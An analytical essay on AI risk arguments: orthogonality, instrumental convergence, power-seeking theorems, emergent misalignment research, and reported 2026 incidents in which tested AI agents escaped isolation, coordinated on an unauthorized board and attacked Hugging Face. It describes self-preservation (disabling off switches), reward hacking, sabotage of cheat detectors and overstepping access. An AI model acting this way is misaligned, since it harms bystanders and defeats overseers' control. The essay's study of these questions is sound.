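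These arguments make a strong case that alien minds are possible and a fair case that most possible minds are alien, but they are much weaker evidence about the minds developers would build. The gene argument explains why humans share a psychology, but it does not show that shared descent is the only way to get a similar one. Birds and bats, for example, evolved wings separately because flight makes similar demands on both. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on an online forum, points out that every highly intelligent creature we know of came from evolution on Earth, and that this evidence can be read in two ways. Perhaps a different origin would produce different motives, or perhaps only a very similar origin can produce high intelligence.

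### The bug-eyed monster

Alien minds are easy to describe, yet people keep imagining human ones. Yudkowsky attributes this to how we evolved to predict other people, which is by putting ourselves in their place. This works because their brains are like ours. When we do the same with anything else, the result is *anthropomorphism*, the expectation of human qualities in something that is not human.

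His best-known example comes from the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with its own evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. The artist probably treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without thinking about the insect's mind.

Yudkowsky then imagined the artist defending the picture. The monster may start out liking hard shells, the artist says, but once it meets human women it will realise that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to prefer it. This repeats the mistake, because a creature that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin. People make much the same mistake when they expect an AI to start with strange goals and then reason its way to decent ones.

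Some experimental evidence suggests that the habit persists even when it contradicts what people believe. Yudkowsky reports a 1996 study by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. They read stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, and then retold the stories or answered questions about them. Their answers implied that God was in one place at a time and did one thing after another. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They also imagined Uncomp as something like a person, though significantly less so than the first group did God.

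The experiment tested how people picture attention and location, not motives, and it did not study any real computer. It gives us a reason to distrust the feeling that an AI would want what we want. But a biased guess can still be right, and our bias is not evidence that a particular AI is alien.

The opposite habit, assuming that an AI must be like other machines, is just as unreliable. Yudkowsky and Soares call it mechanomorphism in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, someone might reason that because lawnmowers are cold and hard, an AI must be cold and unfeeling inside. They may then conclude that the AI will be disgusted by messy human emotions, which makes both mistakes at once, because disgust is an emotion.

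### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the standard form of the claim that alien minds are possible. He argues that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. He calls intelligence and goals orthogonal because either can vary without the other, like positions along two axes at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any purpose, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

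The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also noted that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal you like.

Bostrom connected the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about good and evil and still care only about sand. But he argued that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might even work in a way so strange that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

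The name is confusing because statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In that sense, the thesis would imply that a machine's intelligence tells you nothing about its goals. Since so few of the many possible goals are compatible with human life, disaster would then seem almost certain. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that many people worried about AI move from the modest reading to this drastic one. In a poll it reports on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny and the results conflict, but the essay also points to a published example of the drastic reading, in a paper that cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary".

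On the modest reading, the thesis refutes the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely one is to be unkind.

### Would a clever enough mind see what is right?

One could resist even the modest reading by appealing to *moral realism*, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If morality is like mathematics, a superintelligence should be better at it than we are, and would work out that it ought not to kill people for sand or paperclips.

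The mathematician Olle Häggström names three conditions this hope depends on in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Moral truths have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent has to be able to discover them, and any such agent that knows them has to act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

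Bostrom argued that his thesis would survive even if a *fully rational* agent would grasp the moral facts and obey them, because a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that takes. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. But the man could still be an excellent planner, and an enemy who planned as well as he did would be dangerous whether or not he counted as rational.

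Even if the Tall Order were true, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured their survival. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed it would have reason to rebuild all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested that we might let this happen to almost the entire accessible universe and keep the Milky Way for ourselves.

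Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but does not claim to have disproved it. He treats it as one more uncertainty, which lowers the probability of catastrophe but not to zero. This seems right. Someone who gave the Tall Order an even chance of being true, and trusted the true morality to protect us, would halve their estimate of the danger that depends on alien goals, but the remaining risk could still be too high to accept.

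### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a more recent objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accept that a superintelligence could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but they argue that the two claims cannot be combined because "intelligence" means something different in each. The objection does not mention moral realism, though it may depend on it.

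Müller and Cannon argue that a machine would need *general* intelligence to escape human control, meaning the kind humans have, but more of it. General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to let the child win. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds means to a given end and never questions the end. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

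Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary super-version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a machine that can think widely enough to see the use of killing its opponents can also question its goal.

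Häggström replied that the machine could consider all these thoughts but might not accept them. Greater intelligence makes us less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false, and a superintelligent Go player would see that. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the machine may well agree that sparing people is better, but it has no reason to act on that.

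Häggström also described a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Preserving ecosystems will usually produce fewer, so the machine keeps its goal. Häggström allowed for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it could find, but offer to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the machine rewrote its goal. The machine would then agree because that would result in more paperclips.

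This reply works for a machine with one clear final goal. Häggström admitted that his defence is partly circular, since it assumes that such stable goals are possible, and the Tall Order would make them impossible. He thought humans change their goals so readily because they don't clearly know what they want. A real AI might also have many half-formed aims that conflict, and it could then revise some of them to fit others, as people do. But people who give up a cruel ambition usually do so because it conflicts with sympathy or shame they already have. A machine with no such feelings could reflect indefinitely without becoming kinder.

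Müller and Cannon's objection therefore gives little reassurance by itself. They are right that a machine able to defeat humanity could examine its goals, but they still need a reason to think that doing so would lead it to something close to human morality. That reason has to come from either moral realism or something human in the machine from the start. They also conceded that highly capable instrumental AI might do enormous damage, and if a machine can defeat us without wisdom, it matters little whether philosophers would call it superintelligent.

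### How developers choose a mind

People often argue that alien goals are likely, not just possible, because only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival. Unless we have some special reason to expect one of those goals, they say, we should expect one of the others. This argument depends on a *measure*, a rule for how much weight each possible mind gets. If we use the obvious rule and treat all possible minds as equally likely, the result depends on how we describe the possibilities.

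*Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with a geometry puzzle named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| How you choose the chord | Probability |
|---|---|
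| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the chord | 1/4 |

Each method treats every possibility as equally likely, but the methods give different answers, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. Questions about "a random superintelligence" have the same problem, and also assume a random choice that nobody intends to make.

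In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the blog AI Optimists, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope tested this reasoning on present technology. Their example is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are about 10 to the power of 430 million ways to assign a sum to every pair of such numbers, and almost all of those that fit the 992 examples give nonsense everywhere else. If counting were a good guide, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on every new problem, but it learned to add. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that fitted their training examples almost perfectly but did hardly better than chance on new ones. The adjustable numbers in these bad networks were often close to those in good ones, but ordinary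 training kept producing good networks, which in that experiment scored 98.5 per cent on new examples.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to those of creationists, who calculate that a working protein could never arise by chance. The calculation may be correct, but natural selection does not work by picking proteins at random.

The addition example has limits. Networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so, and nobody has that experience with superintelligences. Each sum also has one right answer that anyone can check. Finally, the new sums were of the same kind as the old ones, whereas a superintelligence would face situations unlike any in its training.

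A reader commenting on *Counting arguments in AI safety* offered a better defense of counting, which is that friendly minds will be a tiny share under any reasonable measure unless you build a lot of specific information about human values into the measure. The author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce something with legs. Yet evolution produced legs without much difficulty, because they were useful. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably. The author accepted that counting should carry some weight, but less the further it is from how developers train AIs.

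Anyone who predicts an alien mind has to explain why training would miss the human-compatible goals, and anyone who predicts a friendly one has to explain how the information about human values gets in. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* offers the simplest suggestion, that developers overwhelmingly do not want to wipe out the world and will choose designs accordingly. This selection effect is real, but it narrows the choice only as far as developers can tell a good mind from a bad one. The bricklayer also selects for a desired result, but knows how to build a wall, whereas the overconfident builders Yudkowsky worried about would not know how to make an AI friendly.

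### Machines that learn from human text

Most of these arguments are older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, mostly written by people. Its developers then train it to be a helpful assistant and to solve problems. In 2012 Bostrom thought that a machine could inherit human motives if someone copied a human brain into software, and that an AI that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Language models make the second claim look doubtful, at least for behaviour. Training on human text produces human-like behaviour fairly easily, and nobody has an obvious way to make such a model care only about sand.

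Some of what these models learn resembles human thought. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Changde Du and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the odd one out of three objects, and collected 4.7 million of these judgements across 1,854 everyday objects. They found 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' choices. People could make sense of these dimensions, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements.

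A model's methods can still be strange. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had learned to give the human explanation separately from learning to add. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a model's account of itself may come from the text it was trained on and not from what goes on inside it, and this is a small example.

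A central worry in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that an AI's mind would be alien to ours. The book's supplement, in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, compares a language model to an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar, each as an individual. Learning this would not make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse because she would start confusing one drunk with another. Similarly, a language model has to predict millions of different people, which is a different task from being any one of them.

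Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict a friend's anger by imagining something like it themselves because the friend's brain is built like their own. A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain to use as a template, so they expect it to predict anger by some method other than becoming angry. They conclude that even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would not be kind. It would be imitating kindness, and whatever produced the imitation would be unknown and not very human.

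The argument shows that good prediction is not enough to make a mind human, because a predictor does not have to resemble what it predicts. But it does not establish that the finished system's motives are alien. We know that the actress has wishes of her own when she leaves the bar, because she is a person. Nobody has shown that a language model has a second set of wishes behind the character it plays. Anthropic proposed in February 2026 that talking to its assistant is like talking to a character in a story that the AI is telling. If nothing behind the story wants anything, the character's motives may be the only ones there are, and the character came from human writing.

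Belrose and Pope go further and reject the idea of an "inner actress", a hidden goal separate from the AI's behaviour. They think an AI has only a collection of habits, which people may find it convenient to describe as a goal. If they are right, training that gets the behaviour right in every situation the system is likely to meet also gets the goal right. That condition is hard to satisfy, because a system that became powerful would meet situations its training had not covered.

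The critics' most direct answer to the book concerns its evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) examines six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares list as signs of alien drives. They include models that blackmailed people or chose to let a person die in invented test scenarios, a model that cheated at programming, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The paper points out that all of this is human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. It also objects that no behaviour could count against the theory, because bad behaviour is taken as evidence of alien motives and good behaviour is dismissed as acting. The same reasoning would cast suspicion on any person who behaves well.

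The people making this argument run an AI company, Mechanize, and so have an interest in the answer, but their point about the six cases is good. The comparison with the colleague is weaker. We trust the colleague partly because we know so much about people in general, including how rarely they poison one another, and the two sides disagree about how far that knowledge applies to AIs.

### Emergent misalignment

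The best test so far of whether models have human-like characters came about by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people, politics or AI. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to dinner.

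On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the retrained model's answers were harmful or hostile, while the original model gave no such answers. The retrained model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice, and chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, and most of its answers remained ordinary. A control model was retrained on code with the same flaws, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not turn hostile, which suggests that the hostility came from examples in which the assistant appeared to be deceiving someone, rather than from flawed code alone.

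Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion adjustable numbers, which is very small by today's standards. When *Nature* published Betley's work in January 2026, the highest rate had reached about 50 per cent, in a newer model than GPT-4o.

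In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe a pattern of internal activity in the affected models that they call a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, the pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the misalignment.

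Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a similar effect that did not begin with harmful examples. Researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the automatic checks, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

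The simplest explanation of these results is that the models have learned a very human way of judging character from behaviour. Someone who secretly sells you faulty code probably can't be trusted in other matters. Training on the faulty code makes a model more likely to take on an untrustworthy character, including its other traits. A mind with utterly alien motives would have no reason to connect bad code with admiration for Nazis. The control experiment also fits this explanation, since writing insecure code for a class doesn't make a teacher untrustworthy. To that extent the evidence favours Barnett and his co-authors.

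This evidence gives less support to the view that developers can choose what they get. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted these characters, and nobody had predicted that 6,000 pieces of bad code would produce one. Human writing includes the thoughts of murderers and tyrants as well as nurses. One reader of Barnett and his co-authors' essay remarked that a human who became superintelligent would also be a serious danger, because that person's wishes would differ from everyone else's. The difference premise may therefore be stronger than the argument needs, since it would be enough if the machine's motives were not reliably the ones its makers intended.

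We also cannot tell from present models how human a superintelligence would be. Language models get their human qualities mainly from human text, but developers now also train them by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical and programming problems. The more a system learns from success at tasks rather than from human writing, the less reason we have to expect its motives to resemble ours. Anthropic's experiment shows that rewards can change a model's character in ways nobody chose. The new character was still a recognisable human type, but that model had first learned from human text.

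## Why different goals would lead to conflict

A machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand might harm people without being hostile to them. The usual explanation is that people use things the machine could use to pursue its goal. Similarly, a company that drains a marsh to build an airport harms the frogs living there because it wants the land, not because it hates frogs.

Yudkowsky and colleagues gave energy as their main example of competition for resources. Superintelligent AIs might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy and put it to uses they consider better than supporting human life. Indifference to humans is also easier to explain than hatred, because a machine will be indifferent unless somebody succeeds in making it care.

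Indifference alone does not produce a conflict, since the sand-counting machine might need only a beach and a small battery. The conflict premise also depends on the claim that machines with very different goals would want large amounts of the same things.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this claim its first well-known form. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he used the example of a robot built to play chess.

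The robot would want to improve itself, because more efficient software would help it play better in every later game. To prevent this, its makers could deny it access to its own code or give it a revulsion to changing itself. Omohundro expected a sufficiently intelligent robot to treat either measure as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine to do the computations it could not do itself.

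He also expected self-improvement to make the robot's preferences more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A system that examines itself would have reason to remove such faults. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may have little to gain by removing them.

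The robot would want to keep its goals. If someone changed it so that it also valued checkers, it would play less chess, which would be a loss by its present standards. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, allows for some exceptions. For example, a system that had become very poor might let a marketer pay to modify its goals. Omohundro mentioned another exception in his talk: a system could give itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms it, and show this to its enemies so that they believe its threats.

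The robot would protect itself, even without a built-in fear of death, because it can't play chess once someone has switched it off. An article in Scientific American makes the same point about a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, which has a strong reason to disable its own off switch.

Finally, the robot would want space, time, matter and energy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. Omohundro thought it would have no built-in reason to care whom it hurt to get them. He expected it to break into other machines to copy itself, and he compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

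No actual chess program behaves like this, and *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that none ever could. Its reason is that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its makers gave it to search. A chess program searches positions on a board, and no position contains an off switch. This is a good answer to the fear that a faster chess computer would become dangerous. It doesn't cover a system whose makers let it write programs and use the internet, because that system may be able to reason about its off switch.

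### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have reasons to fill in their tax returns, he pointed out, but nobody would say they have a drive to. He preferred to speak of *instrumental goals*, which an agent wants only as a means to something else. In his *instrumental convergence thesis*, he argued that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The goals he listed were survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

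In his view, keeping its goals would matter more to a software agent than surviving. An AI that can copy itself can accept losing one copy if another will pursue the same goal. More intelligence isn't always useful either. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

The desire for resources also has limits. An agent without efficient technology may use more resources expanding than it gains, and an agent that starts late may find that its rivals have already taken everything. Bostrom's case is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it could build a self-replicating space probe, launching just one would eventually bring it the resources of other star systems. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use those resources to defend the planet better.

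Bostrom therefore warned against hoping that such a machine would behave well because it needed us. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If destroying humanity would later produce more, it would stop cooperating at once.

### A theorem about power

These arguments rest on examples, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) tries to prove a result about agents in general. A small case illustrates the main idea.

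Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, from which the agent can pick one. It will stay forever in whichever room it enters. Each room has a reward, and the agent cares only about its long-run reward. We know nothing about its tastes, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each room is then equally likely to be the best, so the best room is behind the right door three times in four. If the left room stands for being switched off, most agents of this kind will avoid it.

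The theorem does not require random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the best room is on the right. Whenever the best room is on the left, swapping its reward with that of one fixed room on the right makes the right door the better choice, so the left door can never be the better choice in a majority of the assignments. Turner and his co-authors proved that similar symmetries occur in many environments where an agent can be shut down.

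They define the power of a position as the best result the agent can get from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If each reward is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the room on the left has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three random rewards. They also discuss the video game Pac-Man, which stays on its final screen once a ghost catches the player, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of rewarding those situations therefore make it best to stay alive, even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

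Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits to this result. It covers only agents that act perfectly in a finite environment, and trained systems rarely act perfectly in complicated ones. Designers also try to choose good rewards rather than drawing them at random. The result depends on patience as well. If the agent in the small case cared only about its next step, it would compare the left room with the corridor, and each would be equally likely to have the higher reward. Even for a patient agent, more power is not always the better choice. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of random rewards.

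Thorstad (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the small case, this could mean putting ten rooms behind the left door instead of one. The same counting now gives the left door a 10 in 13 chance of being best. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by adding it. Or they could say that a clever agent would see that all ten rooms amount to the same thing. That is more plausible, but it means that counting rooms is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which is also the lesson of the puzzle about random chords in a circle.

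The theorem shows that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any humanlike fear of death. We can't use it to estimate how likely a real system is to have such a reason, because that depends on the goals its training produces. Turner and his co-authors conjectured that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

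### Is power useful for every goal?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think that power is one of them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes his complaint that the claim that power is convergent can be true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost, then everyone has a reason to want it, but we learn nothing about what anyone will do. According to Thorstad, Gallow also agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but says that getting rid of people could close some options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

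Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the claim and tries to say exactly how much. He imagines an agent whose goals we don't know, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent chooses between positions, and one position gives it more power than another if it offers a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, choosing it can't leave the agent worse off and may leave it better off, so the agent is more likely than not to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died.

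Real choices are rarely this simple, because getting one thing usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an unknown agent will choose. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two options. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will choose A, because it can rule out the one it hates. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest will choose B, because B gives that outcome a 1/2 chance and A gives it at most 1/3. We can't say which option an unknown agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its preferences.

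This difficulty matters less for an agent with a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind Tarsney studies could do better than that, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, and many agents would accept large sacrifices or risks to get it, unless they could expect to do very well without it. If even the strongest agents have no hope of anything like it, Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents will do. The conflict premise therefore depends partly on the power premise, especially on whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest, which Hanson and Yudkowsky dispute.

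Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept whatever topping anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the pizza. But people and machines that wanted different things and wouldn't give way to each other could not all have such power at once.

### Modest goals

Giving machines small goals might not avoid the problem. Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recheck its count indefinitely. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximizes its expected success would continue as long as no other action would improve its chance of success more.

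The example works only if the extra checks use up nothing the agent cares about, as Bostrom himself said. If each check used up even a little of something it cared about, the agent would stop when another was no longer worth it. A deadline would also help, since a machine that cares only about what happens before Friday has no reason to build an empire that would take ten years. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't apply to every possible goal. But a machine can still do a lot of harm before its deadline, and customers will mostly pay for machines with larger goals, such as running a factory for years. The economist Henry Thompson points out that the more tasks people can hand over to such systems, the stronger their reason to build them.

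### Would trade pay better?

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks why a superintelligence with no interest in human welfare would not simply trade with us. His example is a paperclip maker that needs zinc owned by people, which it can buy or steal. Stealing is better for the machine if nobody punishes it, but a severe enough penalty makes buying better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buying is worth 5 to the machine, unpunished theft 8 and punished theft −3. It should then buy if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 3 in 11.

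Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time. If people can't punish the machine but can move to a rival machine's territory, it has to limit how much it steals or they will leave. If they can't leave, a patient machine will act like a sensible dictator and take only part of what they make, because people who lose everything produce less the next year. If the machine has no long-term stake in their output, people can threaten to make only what they need to survive unless it pays in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the machine and it is short-sighted.

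These incentives show that power and alien goals need not lead straight to disaster, but they work only while living people are worth more to the machine than the resources they use up. A farmer has good reason to look after his horses until he buys a tractor. A superintelligence that could run its own mines and factories more cheaply might gain nothing from human labour but still have uses for our land and energy. If it were patient, it would then have more reason to replace us, because it would give more weight to future savings. Legal penalties also require governments able and willing to impose them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that rivalry between the United States and China could lead both to weaken their safety rules.

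### Some power and all of it

Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they were sure to get away with it. Thorstad uses this comparison to separate three claims that are often conflated in arguments about power: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bostrom's thesis goes from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, but only the third would establish the conflict premise. An agent usually cares about several things, and one of them may keep it from using the most effective means to another.

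Thorstad grants that AIs may not want exactly what we want. A machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but would not threaten anyone. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that this outweighed their loss. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recognizes that this takes several steps. He argues that agents with problematic goals may by default try to gain and keep power, and that people could end up permanently disempowered if the agents are capable enough or if enough of them fail in this way. Adam Bales, in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2025), distinguishes an AI gaining power from people losing it, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other.

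Thorstad's distinction is sound, but the comparison with bank robbery is less reassuring than it looks. People refrain from robbery because they care about others, or about fairness and the law. According to the difference premise, an AI would by default lack such motives, so anyone who fully accepts that premise has little reason to expect restraint. There is more reason to expect it if language models have absorbed a good deal of human morality, though the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that training can easily damage that morality.

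### What AI agents have done

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, whose computer security skills it had been testing.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the test was supposed to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test.

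This case is much closer to Omohundro's chess robot than anything that existed in 2008. The agents sought information and access to other computers as a means to something else, and the limits of the test did not hold them. Their interest in the test's scorer extended into the real world, which counts against the view that a program's goal has no meaning outside the space its makers defined. They did not need to bear any ill will toward Hugging Face, a bystander whose systems were useful to them.

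The incident is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, which is a claim about agents with different final goals, because these agents came from one company and were taking the same test. Breaking into computers was also the kind of skill the test measured, so they may have carried the exercise too far rather than discovered for themselves that force is useful. Around 500 of them did not join in. Wanting to know how a test is scored is also very different from wanting to survive or to rule anyone. Even METR's conclusion about motives is uncertain, because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude's was when it explained how it added two numbers.

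Other incidents are harder to interpret. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The tests had been running with faulty settings since April, so the models may not have detected that they had left the exercise.

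A controlled experiment avoids some of this uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with some of its safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

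## Why friendliness is hard to specify and to build in

The case for friendly AI research also depends on the claim that competent developers with good intentions would probably still give a machine the wrong goals. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI never told them to. If developers could easily give a machine good goals, an incident like that would call for more careful work, but hardly for a new field of research.

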